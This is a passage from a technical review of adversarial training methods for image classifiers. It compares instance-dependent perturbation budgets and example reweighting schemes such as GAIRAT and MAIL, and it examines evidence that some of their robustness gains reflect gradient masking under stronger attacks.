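Here x′ ranges over inputs within the budget and k over the classes. If no such input exists, FAT uses the worst input within the budget, as usual. The implementation changes PGD only slightly, stopping it τ steps after the first misclassification, with τ between 0 and 3. Setting τ to the full number of steps restores ordinary adversarial training.

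The justification is that an example an attack can flip counts as one error, however far past the boundary the attack could push it, so a bound on the number of errors does not require the largest loss. Zhang and colleagues prove such a bound and show that it is tighter than the one behind TRADES. But the bound holds for the current classifier, and correcting the mildest adversarial example does not guarantee that stronger ones will fail afterwards. FAT relies on later rounds of training to find the stronger examples, and the average number of PGD steps it runs before stopping does rise as training goes on.

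### HAT: limiting excess distance

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, instead attribute the loss of clean accuracy to adversarial training pushing the boundary further out than necessary in certain directions. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess and attributes the trade-off partly to it.

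Helper-based adversarial training, or HAT, adds a third term to the TRADES loss. In the form that *HALO* (2025) gives, the loss on one example is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,L(\theta,x+2\delta,\tilde y)$$

The helper example x + 2δ doubles the adversarial perturbation δ. Its label ỹ is the prediction at x + δ of a second network, trained without attacks. If that network predicts "deer" for an attacked image of a bird, HAT trains the robust network to predict "bird" at x + δ and "deer" at x + 2δ, so the boundary should settle between them. If the second network still predicts "bird", the helper has the true label and pushes the boundary outwards.

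HAT is also meant to keep training from moving the decision boundary too far. It keeps the full perturbation budget for near-boundary examples and limits the boundary's movement from the far side instead.

### One point under each method

Suppose a correctly classified point is 3/255 from the decision boundary, with ε = 8/255. There are two classes, and the logit margin starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.2 for each 1/255 of attack. For FAT, PGD takes ten steps of 0.8/255, and for IAAT, the boundary stays fixed. The last column shows the attacked input's pull on the true logit, 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class.

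| Training | Change to the input (1/255) | Probability of true class | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform budget | 8 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| MMA | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IAAT, first epoch after warm-up | 7.81 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| IAAT, 27th epoch after warm-up | 2.87 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| FAT, τ = 0 | 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| FAT, τ = 3 | 5.6 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Weakening the attack also reduces the example's influence on training, so a smaller budget acts partly as a smaller weight. Under MMA, the reduction is about a third, even before its coefficient of 2/3. GAIRAT would instead give the same point a larger weight. The attack on it takes four steps to succeed, so κ is 4 and the weight before normalisation is 0.88, compared with 0.00005 for a safe point.

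IAAT takes 27 epochs to reach a radius the point can withstand. Until then, it attacks the point at radii larger than its distance to the boundary, much as uniform training does. HAT applies its consistency penalty at the full 8/255 and places the helper at 16/255. If the helper's label is the other class, the network already gives that class a probability of 0.93 at the helper, so the extra term has little effect on this point. The term would have more effect if the boundary later moved out towards 16/255.

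### What the methods originally reported

The table gives the original CIFAR-10 results at a test budget of 8/255. "Combined PGD" counts an example as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all 320 attacks, some run on the network itself and some transferred from other networks.

| Comparison | Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Uniform, 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | Combined PGD |
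| MMA | MMA, d<sub>max</sub> = 12/255 | 88.59 | 43.42 | Combined PGD |
| MMA | MMA, d<sub>max</sub> = 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | Combined PGD |
| IAAT | Uniform, 8/255 | 86.85 | 44.84 | PGD-1000 |
| IAAT | IAAT | 91.34 | 46.54 | PGD-1000 |
| FAT | Uniform, 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 | PGD-20 |
| FAT | FAT, 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | PGD-20 |
| FAT | FAT, 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | PGD-20 |

IAAT has the most striking result, with 4.5 points more clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy. (Another table in the same paper lists 90.67% clean accuracy for what appears to be the same network.) But under attacks transferred from an independently trained copy, its accuracy was 58.20%, compared with 62.77% for uniform training. The smaller ResNet-18 gained 4.1 points on clean images and lost 1.2 under PGD-1000.

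Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. *HALO* reports robust accuracy similar to that of TRADES, with a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

### Does robustness pay for the clean accuracy?

One objection is that the gains in clean accuracy may come simply from weaker attacks during training, since uniform training at 4/255 also raises clean accuracy. Some of the results fit this explanation. MMA with d<sub>max</sub> at 12/255 gains 3.5 points on clean images and loses 3.1 under attack. On ImageNet, where the baseline trained at 16/255, IAAT raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71%. Under PGD-1000, which here tried to force a randomly chosen wrong class, accuracy rose from 50.89% to 61.52% at 4/255 but fell from 35.82% to 22.72% at 16/255. A smaller budget for every example would be expected to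 produce this pattern.

Balaji and colleagues have a good reply for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained networks with every uniform budget from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotted clean against robust accuracy. IAAT lies beyond the resulting curve on both data sets, so no uniform budget in that range matches it on both measures. This is the right comparison, and the other methods should be tested the same way.

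Ding and colleagues reply that robustness at a single test budget is an arbitrary target, since a defender rarely knows how large an attack will be. They average robust accuracy over eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. On this average, MMA with d<sub>max</sub> at 32/255 scores 22.5% and uniform training at 8/255 scores 20.0%. Uniform training at 16/255 scores 23.2%, but its clean accuracy is only 68.9%. A published TRADES network, which uses a uniform budget, beats that version of MMA on both clean accuracy (84.9%) and the average (23.7%). MMA does better only against attacks of 16/255 and above. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, also found MMA well below uniform training under AutoAttack.

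Because FAT loses less clean accuracy, it can train with a larger perturbation budget. At 16/255, its clean accuracy is about the same as the uniform baseline's and its PGD-20 accuracy is four points higher, but that baseline is weak. The equal-weight network in GAIRAT's later comparison, which has the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy, reached about 52% under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint, against FAT's 49.86%. Choosing that checkpoint on the test set inflates the later figure a little, but probably not by two points. With TRADES as the base method, FAT mostly shifts the balance between clean and PGD-20 accuracy rather than improving it. At 8/255, it gains 1.7 points on clean images and loses 0.6 under PGD-20, while at 16/255 its clean accuracy is 0.5 points below that of TRADES and its PGD-20 accuracy is 0.5 points above.

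### Budgets that rise for safe examples

More recent methods put at least as much effort into attacking safe examples harder. Fakorede and colleagues compute each budget from the probability margin m of the clean image:

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha m_i}$$

With ε = 8/255 and α = 0.58, their setting for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, budgets range from 4.5/255 for a confidently misclassified image to 14.3/255 for a confidently correct one. The point in the worked example, with a probability margin of 0.29, would get 9.5/255. Correctly classified examples near the boundary get smaller budgets than confidently correct ones, but never less than the usual 8/255. Setting budgets this way takes almost no computation, whereas MMA and IAAT have to search for each radius.

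A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 49.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 47.95% for uniform training, while clean accuracy fell from 84.10% to 83.78%. A second version bases the budget on the gap between the true class's probability and those of the other classes, and never sets it below 8/255 for any image. It reached 50.01%. Since reducing the budget for misclassified images made no visible difference, the gain probably comes from stronger attacks on safe images. The training schedule may also contribute, because both versions spend their first 80 epochs at 4/255.

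*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead sets budgets by ranking the images in each batch by the network's confidence. An image's budget therefore depends on the other images in its batch, as its weight does in GAIRAT. The method also adjusts the training labels, so its results cannot be credited to the budgets alone. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) builds on HAT by adding adversarial examples from earlier epochs. It gives these examples more weight when the network assigns their true class a low probability, and so combines HAT's limit on excess distance with extra weight for vulnerable inputs.

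None of these methods tests on its own the original claim that near-boundary examples in particular need a weaker attack. MMA and IAAT also attack some safe examples harder than usual, and FAT also weakens the attack on misclassified ones. A direct test would lower the budget only for near-boundary examples and keep the rest at 8/255.

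## How closeness is measured and what weights follow

A method that treats near-boundary examples differently must first identify them. Nobody can compute exact distances to the decision boundary for a deep network, so every method uses a substitute. GAIRAT counts attack steps, while MAIL and Zeng and colleagues use probability margins. If the substitute ranks examples wrongly, the method gives weight to the wrong ones. Even a correct ranking doesn't determine how much weight each example should get.

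### What a step count measures

GAIRAT's κ is the number of steps PGD needs to make the model misclassify an image, and *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* uses κ times the step size to approximate the image's distance to the boundary. When the attack succeeds, this product is an upper bound on the true distance, because no pixel has moved further, but it can be far too large. In the paper's ResNet-18 experiments, each step is 2/255 and the budget is 8/255, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the budget after four steps. A κ of 7 would imply a distance of 14/255, yet the misclassified image is within 8/255 of the original. Beyond four steps, κ mostly reflects how long PGD had to search inside the budget.

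In their paper on probability margins, Wang and colleagues object that κ takes only a few values. A ten-step attack allows 11, and the highest is ambiguous. A κ of 10 can mean that no attack within the budget can flip the image, that the attack flips it at the tenth step, or that a better attack would flip it. They found that a small share of the CIFAR-10 images with κ = 10 were still vulnerable, yet GAIRAT gives every image with κ = 10 almost no weight.

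They also object that κ depends on the path of the attack. In their example, the model still classified an image correctly after 50 steps of PGD, so the image's κ was 50, although the loss had stopped rising at about step 14. When they added momentum and chose the best step size at each step, the attack made the model misclassify the same image at step 15. (A figure caption in the paper gives 14, perhaps because the count there starts from zero.) With K = 50 and λ = 0, GAIRAT's formula gives this image a weight of 0.00005 under the first attack and 0.98 under the second.

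This is only one image. Wang and colleagues point out that counting the improved attack's steps would not give a usable distance either, because the steps vary in length. Their broader evidence is a plot of probability margins against κ. Images with a κ of 7 have nearly the same typical margin as images with a κ of 9, and margins vary widely at each κ. The plot shows that the two measures disagree, but not which is closer to the true distance.

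### MAIL and its three margins

Wang and colleagues propose three replacements for κ. Write p<sub>k</sub>(x) for the probability of class k on the clean input x, x̂ for the input after the full attack, and x̂<sub>κ</sub> for the input at the step where the prediction first changes:

$$m^{\text{nat}}=p_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x)$$

$$m^{\text{adv}}=p_y(\hat x)-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat x)$$

$$m^{\text{dif}}=p_y(x)-p_y(\hat x_\kappa)$$

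The margin m<sup>nat</sup> is the probability margin on the clean input, and m<sup>adv</sup> is the same margin after the attack. The third measure, m<sup>dif</sup>, is how much probability the true class loses as the attack moves the input to the decision boundary. With two classes and an attack that only just succeeds, the true class ends at about 0.5, so m<sup>dif</sup> is about half of m<sup>nat</sup>. Wang and colleagues drop m<sup>dif</sup> because it adds little to m<sup>nat</sup>, and they use m<sup>adv</sup> in their main experiments.

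All three margins vary continuously, and Wang and colleagues also call them path-independent. That is true of m<sup>nat</sup>, which involves no attack. The attacked margin m<sup>adv</sup> is path-independent only in that two attacks ending at the same input give the same value. If PGD stalls, it ends at the wrong input, where the margin is too high. The image that survived 50 steps was still correctly classified at the end, so its m<sup>adv</sup> was positive and MAIL would also have rated it fairly safe.

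MAIL, short for margin-aware instance reweighting learning, turns the margin into a weight with a sigmoid function:

$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(m-\beta)}}$$

The offset β is the margin at which the weight is one half, and the slope γ sets how quickly the weight falls around that point. At γ = 0 all weights are equal, while a very large γ makes the weight nearly 1 below β and nearly 0 above it. For margins well above β, the weight shrinks like e<sup>−γm</sup>, the form that Zeng and colleagues use. For margins well below β, it levels off at 1, so MAIL, unlike their formula, stops increasing the weight once an example is badly misclassified.

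MAIL also rescales the weights to average 1 over the batch, but its training steps are otherwise the same as GAIRAT's. All weights stay at 1 for the first 74 of 100 epochs, until the learning rate drops. MAIL-AT, the version built on plain adversarial training, uses γ = 10 and β = −0.5. MAIL-TRADES uses γ = 2 and β = 0, and applies the weights only to the TRADES penalty, so all examples keep equal weight in the loss on clean images.

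Wang and colleagues argue for measuring margins with probabilities instead of logits because the typical size of logit margins may differ between classes, which makes them hard to compare. In their test with MAIL-TRADES on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.6% with probability margins and 49.2% with logit margins, while the two were almost equal under PGD. Part of the AutoAttack gap may come from the slope, since a γ suited to probability margins, which lie between −1 and 1, is much steeper on logit margins, which are unbounded.

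Another of their comparisons suggests that fine distinctions between margins hardly matter. A rule with only two weights, 0.8 for examples at or below β and 0.2 for the rest, reached 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 50.6% for the sigmoid, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points. If two weights do nearly as well as a continuous range, κ's main defect is probably not that it takes few values.

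### Local reweighting

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue instead, in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, that whether an example is safe depends on the attack, so no single ranking of examples can be right. In a network trained with GAIRAT, they identified the 10,000 most vulnerable of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under PGD, then under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and got different sets of images. They also found that GAIRAT gives about four-fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2, so an image that looks safe under PGD but is vulnerable to another attack gets little weight.

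In their comparison, Gao and colleagues change the measure along with the attack, ranking images by the probability of the true class under PGD but by the probability margin under Carlini–Wagner. The two measures can rank the same attacked images differently. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.40 for the true class and 0.35 and 0.25 for the others looks more vulnerable by the first measure than an image with 0.45 for the true class and 0.50 and 0.05 for the others, even though the network misclassifies only the second.

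An image's distance to the decision boundary does not depend on the attack. If two attacks give different results for the same image, either at least one of them has failed to find the worst change, or the score used to compare them is a poor measure of distance.

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, LRAT, attacks each image in several ways and weights each attacked version separately. With m attacks, the loss for image i is

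$$\Big[C-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_{ij}\Big]_+\,\ell(x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_{ij}\,\ell(\hat x_{ij}),\qquad \omega_{ij}=2\sqrt{1-V_{ij}}$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, x̂<sub>ij</sub> is the image after attack j, and V<sub>ij</sub> is the score for that attack, which is lower for more vulnerable images. The bracket, which counts as zero when negative, adds weight to the clean image if the attacked versions receive too little, so training never discards an image. With C = 0.1, the value Gao and colleagues chose, the bracket matters only for images that the network classifies with near certainty under every attack.

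The total weight in LRAT varies between images, although Gao and colleagues describe the method as reweighting only within each image's set of attacked versions. Suppose one image has a true-class probability of 0.05 under PGD and a margin of −0.9 under Carlini–Wagner, and these values are 0.95 and 0.9 for another. Their total weights are 4.7 and 1.1. LRAT therefore favours vulnerable images, though far more mildly than GAIRAT does.

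On a ResNet-18, LRAT reached 53.0% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 51.2% for equal weights, and 50.5% under Carlini–Wagner, compared with 49.7%. Both methods reached 48.6% under AutoAttack. LRAT therefore did better only against the two attacks it trained on, and some of that gain may come from training on Carlini–Wagner, because the equal-weight baseline trained on PGD alone.

One of Gao and colleagues' own experiments also counts against the explanation. If GAIRAT did badly under Carlini–Wagner only because it had trained on PGD, training it on Carlini–Wagner should have solved the problem. They tried this, and accuracy under Carlini–Wagner showed the same drop. They conclude that GAIRAT's weight function suits only PGD, but the result is also consistent with such steep weights being a problem under any attack.

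### When margins rank examples by distance

A large margin guarantees some distance if the network's output cannot change too fast. If changing the input by some amount changes the margin by at most L times that amount, an input with margin m is safe against every change smaller than m/L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this result to detect attacks. But m/L is only a lower bound on the distance, so an image with a larger margin can still be easier to attack. With L = 10, for example, the bound allows one image to have a margin of 1.5 and a distance of 0.2, and another to have a margin of 1.0 and a distance of 0.3.

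In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins rank all inputs in the same order as their distances to the boundary. They prove that the logit margin can identify vulnerable inputs perfectly if and only if the network is margin-consistent. Perfect identification means that for every budget ε, some cutoff on the margin separates the inputs within ε of the boundary from the rest. If even one pair of inputs is in the wrong order, some budget has no such cutoff.

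To see how close real networks come, they estimated the distance of all 10,000 test images in each of 32 adversarially trained networks, using an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. They then computed Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that margin and distance rank in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are ranked in the same order.

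| Networks | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 84% to 91% |
| DyART, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | about 72% |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 87% to 93% |

In most robust networks, the logit margin is a good but imperfect guide to distance. For a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, a cutoff that catches 95% of the vulnerable test images also flags 23% of the safe ones. For the MMA network, a cutoff that catches the same share flags 83% of the safe ones. The two exceptions, MMA and DyART, both try to increase distances directly, so the margin can be a poor guide to distance even when a method enlarges distances.

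Ngnawé and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a network's inner layers roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. The final layer is linear, so a margin there converts easily into a distance. When the inner layers stretch some directions more than others, the margin no longer tracks the distance to the boundary, but the inner-layer outputs may still contain information about that distance. A small extra network, trained on the inner-layer outputs and estimated distances of 5,000 images, raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.62 for DyART.

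These results support the use of margins only indirectly. Ngnawé and colleagues measured margins on clean test images in finished networks, whereas MAIL uses margins on attacked training images during training. They warn that margin consistency may disappear if training continues until the network fits its data almost perfectly. They also define the margin as the gap between the two highest logits, whatever the true class. For misclassified images, this gives the distance to a change of prediction, so the results do not show what a negative margin measures.

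Probability margins and logit margins rank examples the same way when there are two classes, but may rank them differently when there are more. An example with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, with the true class first, has a probability margin of 0.20 and a logit margin of 0.51. An example with probabilities of 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 has a smaller probability margin, 0.18, but a larger logit margin, 0.60.

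The margin also depends only on the strongest rival class, which may not be the class an attack reaches. Suppose the true class leads rival A by 1.0 and rival B by 1.5. If an attack can close the gap to A at a rate of 2 per unit of change and the gap to B at a rate of 5, the boundary with A is 0.5 away and the boundary with B is closer, at 0.3. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* reports that on CIFAR-10 a significant number of attacked images are classified as something other than the clean image's strongest rival class, and that this happens more often in more robust networks.

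The method in that paper, BiLAW, therefore feeds the margins against all the classes into a small neural network that outputs the weight. BiLAW first makes a trial update of the classifier with the current weights. It then adjusts the weighting network to reduce the robust loss on 1,000 held-out images, and finally updates the classifier with the new weights. A training image gains weight if learning from it also lowers the held-out loss. That loss counts every image equally, so BiLAW uses unequal training weights only to improve an equally weighted objective.

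Measuring distances directly would avoid these problems, but Xu and colleagues, who designed DyART, found that running a smallest-change attack throughout training takes too much computation. They instead train on an approximation to the distance that takes less computation.

### Four attacked examples

Suppose the margins are accurate and four examples have probability margins of −0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0.6 after the attack. The first two are on the wrong side of the boundary, the third is on it, and the fourth is still classified correctly. The table gives each example's share of the total weight.

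| Weights | Margin −0.8 | Margin −0.5 | Margin 0 | Margin 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Zeng and colleagues, e<sup>−2m</sup> | 55% | 30% | 11% | 3% |
| MAIL-AT, γ = 10, β = −0.5 | 65% | 34% | 0.5% | 0% |
| MAIL-TRADES, γ = 2, β = 0 | 36% | 32% | 22% | 10% |

For MAIL-AT, the weights before normalisation are 0.953, 0.5, 0.0067 and 0.00002, which add up to 1.46. Dividing 0.953 by 1.46 gives the 65% in the table. (For MAIL-TRADES, the shares apply only to the penalty.)

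All three schemes give the example on the boundary less weight than equal weighting does, and they give the most weight to the example furthest on the wrong side. Weights of e<sup>−2|m|</sup>, which fall with distance from the boundary on either side, would order the four examples differently, giving them 11%, 20%, 53% and 16%.

The designers intended to favour misclassified examples. Wang and colleagues call these examples the most critical and say that they should have the largest weights, and Zeng and colleagues' rule also weights them most heavily. But the usual justification, that examples near the boundary are easy to flip and help to place it, does not support giving the most weight to an example with an attacked margin of −0.8. The attacked margin also does not distinguish a near-boundary image that the attack pushed a long way from an image that the network already misclassified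 badly when clean.

When an example's attacked margin is zero, its distance is about equal to the budget, and a slight improvement would let it withstand the attack. The example at −0.8 needs a large improvement before it adds anything to robust accuracy, yet MAIL-AT gives it more than 140 times the weight of the one at 0.

Cross-entropy increases the imbalance. With two classes, the true-class probabilities in the four examples are 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, the examples therefore contribute 38%, 32%, 21% and 9% of the total gradient magnitude on the true-class logits. These shares are almost the same as MAIL-TRADES's weights. Under MAIL-AT, the two misclassified examples contribute 99.7% of the total.

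GAIRAT's weights do not follow from these margins, because κ records when the attack first caused an image to be misclassified, not the image's margin after the attack. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image with a κ of 7 gets about one twenty-eighth of the weight of one with a κ of 5, although both were correctly classified when clean and misclassified during the attack. GAIRAT also gives almost no weight to images that just withstand the attack and end up just inside the boundary.

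Such extreme weights are avoidable. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI systems to design machine-learning methods, GPT-5.4 proposed

$$0.35+0.65\,\max\!\big(1-p_y,\;\sigma(-\text{logit margin})\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. The largest possible weight is then less than three times the smallest. The logit margin has no effect, however. The term σ(−margin) equals the strongest rival's probability divided by the sum of that probability and p<sub>y</sub>, which can never exceed 1 − p<sub>y</sub>. The weight therefore depends only on the probability of the true class, as MART's does.

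DyART's exponential loss is more like weighting examples by their closeness to the decision boundary. It applies only to correctly classified examples within a maximum distance of the boundary. For these examples, the gradient of the loss with respect to the distance R has magnitude e<sup>−αR</sup>, so it is largest for those nearest the boundary.

There is some evidence that favouring misclassified examples is useful. BiLAW does not specify in advance which examples its weighting network should favour, yet the images the network weighted heavily were typically ones that the classifier got wrong. However, the network learned its weights by reducing cross-entropy on held-out images, and badly misclassified images contribute heavily to that loss. A network trained to reduce the number of errors might have given more weight to examples closer to the boundary.

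## Whether the gains hold under stronger attacks

GAIRAT, MAIL and MART all raised robust accuracy under PGD. But accuracy under any single attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack within the perturbation budget. A training method can raise accuracy under PGD by making the network harder to fool, or merely by making its weak points harder for PGD to find. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing the network with stronger attacks.

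### Rescaling the logits

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked GAIRAT with a small variation on PGD. While computing the gradient, they multiplied all the network's logits by a constant α before the softmax, where α = 1 gives ordinary PGD. They then gave the attacked image to the network without the scaling. The scaling changes no predictions, so it affects only the attack's direction.

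The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with PGD+ again standing for 40 steps from each of five starting points.

| Training | PGD-20, as reported (%) | PGD-20, α = 10 (%) | PGD+, as reported (%) | PGD+, α = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| FAT | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

Rescaling cuts GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD-20 from about 54% to 44%, while the other two methods seem to become more robust. However, the "as reported" figures in the table match those for the last checkpoints in the GAIRAT paper, while Hitaj and colleagues measured the others. They used a GAIRAT network they had retrained and publicly released networks for the other two methods. The rise from 46.73% to 52.61% for equal weights therefore comes from comparing two different networks.

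Their plots avoid this problem by varying α from 0.01 to 100 on the same network. Accuracy is lowest at α = 1 (ordinary PGD) for equal-weight training and FAT, but at α = 10 for GAIRAT.

### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when it resists gradient-based attacks because the gradients are uninformative, even though successful attacks exist within the budget. The gradient of the cross-entropy shows how this can happen. With z<sub>k</sub> for the logit of class k, p<sub>k</sub> for its probability and y for the true class,

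$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla_x\,(z_k-z_y)$$

Each term points in the direction that increases one incorrect class's score relative to the true class's, and the attack follows the average of these directions, weighted by the incorrect classes' probabilities.

Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a logit of 0.5, the strongest rival 0.4 and the other eight classes 0. The attacker only has to close a gap of 0.1, but the strongest rival has just 16% of the weight in the sum. The other eight classes have the remaining 84%, and their directions may conflict with the strongest rival's. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the strongest rival's share to 87%, so the attack moves mostly towards that class.

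The same scaling can make an attack fail on a confident network. If the true class's logit is 12 above every other, multiplying the logits by 10 widens the gap to 120. The other classes' probabilities are then around 10<sup>−52</sup>, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient vanishes, and the attack stops changing the input. This probably explains why scaling up helps attacks against GAIRAT, which leaves logit margins small, but not against equal-weight training.

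Running PGD for longer does not expose the problem. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* tested its networks with 10 to 100 steps and took the levelling-off of accuracy as a sign that the attack had converged, but an attack that follows a poor direction can also converge. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 very fine steps barely lower GAIRAT's accuracy.

### MAIL's own comparison

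The paper that introduced MAIL contains some of the clearest evidence against GAIRAT, and some against MAIL itself. Wang and colleagues trained each method five times on CIFAR-10 and tested it with several attacks. The table gives the averages for a ResNet-18, with PGD run for 100 steps.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
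| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| MART | 82.28 | 53.50 | 51.59 | 48.40 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

GAIRAT leads equal-weight training by 5.9 points under PGD but trails it by 11.6 under AutoAttack. Another table in the paper gives GAIRAT 36.32% under AutoAttack, still 8.6 points behind. Most of GAIRAT's drop in accuracy already appears under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly targets the strongest rival class, as expected if conflicting directions are the cause. Wang and colleagues also suspect masked gradients.

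MAIL-AT has the largest gain under PGD, 6.3 points, but scores 0.7 points below equal weights under AutoAttack. Its margins prevent a drop as large as GAIRAT's. The pattern is the same with a wide network, WRN-32-10, where equal weights reach 48.46% under AutoAttack, MAIL-AT 47.10% and GAIRAT 40.30%.

MART does better, beating equal weights by 3.5 points under AutoAttack. But it also changes the loss in other ways, so this result does not show that the weighting helped.

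### An independent re-run

Kanai and colleagues retrained each method three times to compare it with their own loss. Besides PGD-100 and AutoAttack, they used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from how the loss changes at randomly perturbed inputs instead of computing it directly. The first three columns below are for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and the last is for a WRN-34-10.

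| Training | PGD-100 (%) | SPSA (%) | AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack, wide network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 52.5 | 56.8 | 48.0 | 51.9 |
| MART | 54.0 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 50.4 |
| MMA | 51.6 | 56.3 | 37.2 | 43.1 |
| GAIRAT | 62.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 | 41.8 |
| MAIL | 55.0 | 49.1 | 39.6 | 43.3 |

An attacker with access to the gradients should do at least as well as one who has to estimate them. Against equal weights, PGD, which uses the gradients, leaves 52.5% of images correctly classified, while SPSA, which estimates them, leaves 56.8%. But SPSA lowers GAIRAT's accuracy almost 15 points further than PGD does, and MAIL's almost six points further. This is hard to explain unless the gradients give PGD poor directions for its attack. Kanai and colleagues also found that GAIRAT and MAIL have the smallest input gradients of the cross-entropy among the methods they compared, although the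 gradients of individual logits are larger. That would follow if the directions toward different wrong classes partly cancelled out.

MMA shows no such reversal, but its accuracy is 14 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A network can therefore look sound in the comparison with SPSA and still have weaknesses that PGD misses. MMA's clean accuracy is 85.5%, compared with 81.6% for equal weights, so its gain on unattacked images partly offsets its loss in robustness.

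The ranking also holds beyond CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL score 3.9 to 8 points lower than equal weights on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. MART scores 1.3 points higher than equal weights on SVHN and ties with them on CIFAR-100.

### Why the two results for MAIL differ

Under AutoAttack, MAIL-AT scored 0.7 points below equal weights in tests by its designers, Wang and colleagues, but 8.4 points below in the re-run by Kanai and colleagues. Of that 7.7-point difference, 3.1 points come from the baseline, since equal weights reached 44.9% in the original tests and 48.0% in the re-run. The stronger baseline also helps to explain why MART appears to help in the first study and to do slight harm in the second.

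The other 4.6 points come from MAIL's own score, which was 44.2% in one study and 39.6% in the other. Its offset β was −0.5 in the original experiments and +0.5 in the re-run. This may be only a difference in sign convention, since Kanai and colleagues used the loss function from MAIL's published code. If the difference is real, then for four examples with attacked margins of −0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0.6, the original offset gives almost all the weight to the first two, while the new one gives shares of 31%, 31%, 30% and 8%. The new weights are more even across these examples, so it is not obvious why they would do more harm.

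The length of weighted training is a more likely cause. MAIL's designers kept all weights equal for 74 of 100 epochs. Kanai and colleagues trained for up to 200 epochs and describe an initial period of equal weights for GAIRAT but none for MAIL. If the weights applied from the start, they had far longer to affect the network. Kanai and colleagues also used an initial learning rate ten times higher and a weight decay seven times lower.

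The choice of checkpoint may make the problem worse. Kanai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD. This rule is sensible when PGD is reliable, but when gradients are masked, it may favour the checkpoint with the strongest masking.

No experiment separates these causes. In all the studies, plain adversarial training is no more robust to AutoAttack with MAIL's weights than with equal weights, and only the size of the shortfall differs.

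### The reply from GAIRAT's designers

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* concedes that GAIRAT resists PGD much better than some other attacks. It argues that a network trained against one attack cannot be expected to withstand all of them, and suggests including more attacks in training. It describes the drop under Carlini–Wagner as a common defect of defences tested only by experiment.

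Equal-weight training tests this reply, because it also trains only on PGD. In the re-run, it loses 4.5 points between PGD-100 and AutoAttack, while GAIRAT loses 24.3. Under Carlini–Wagner, its accuracy is 50.0%, compared with 40.0% for GAIRAT. Training on one attack may explain the 4.5-point loss, but it doesn't explain the other roughly 20 points that GAIRAT loses, and the weights are the main difference between the methods. The attack by Hitaj and colleagues is also PGD, with one constant changed. When Gao and colleagues trained GAIRAT on Carlini–Wagner examples, it remained weak against that attack.

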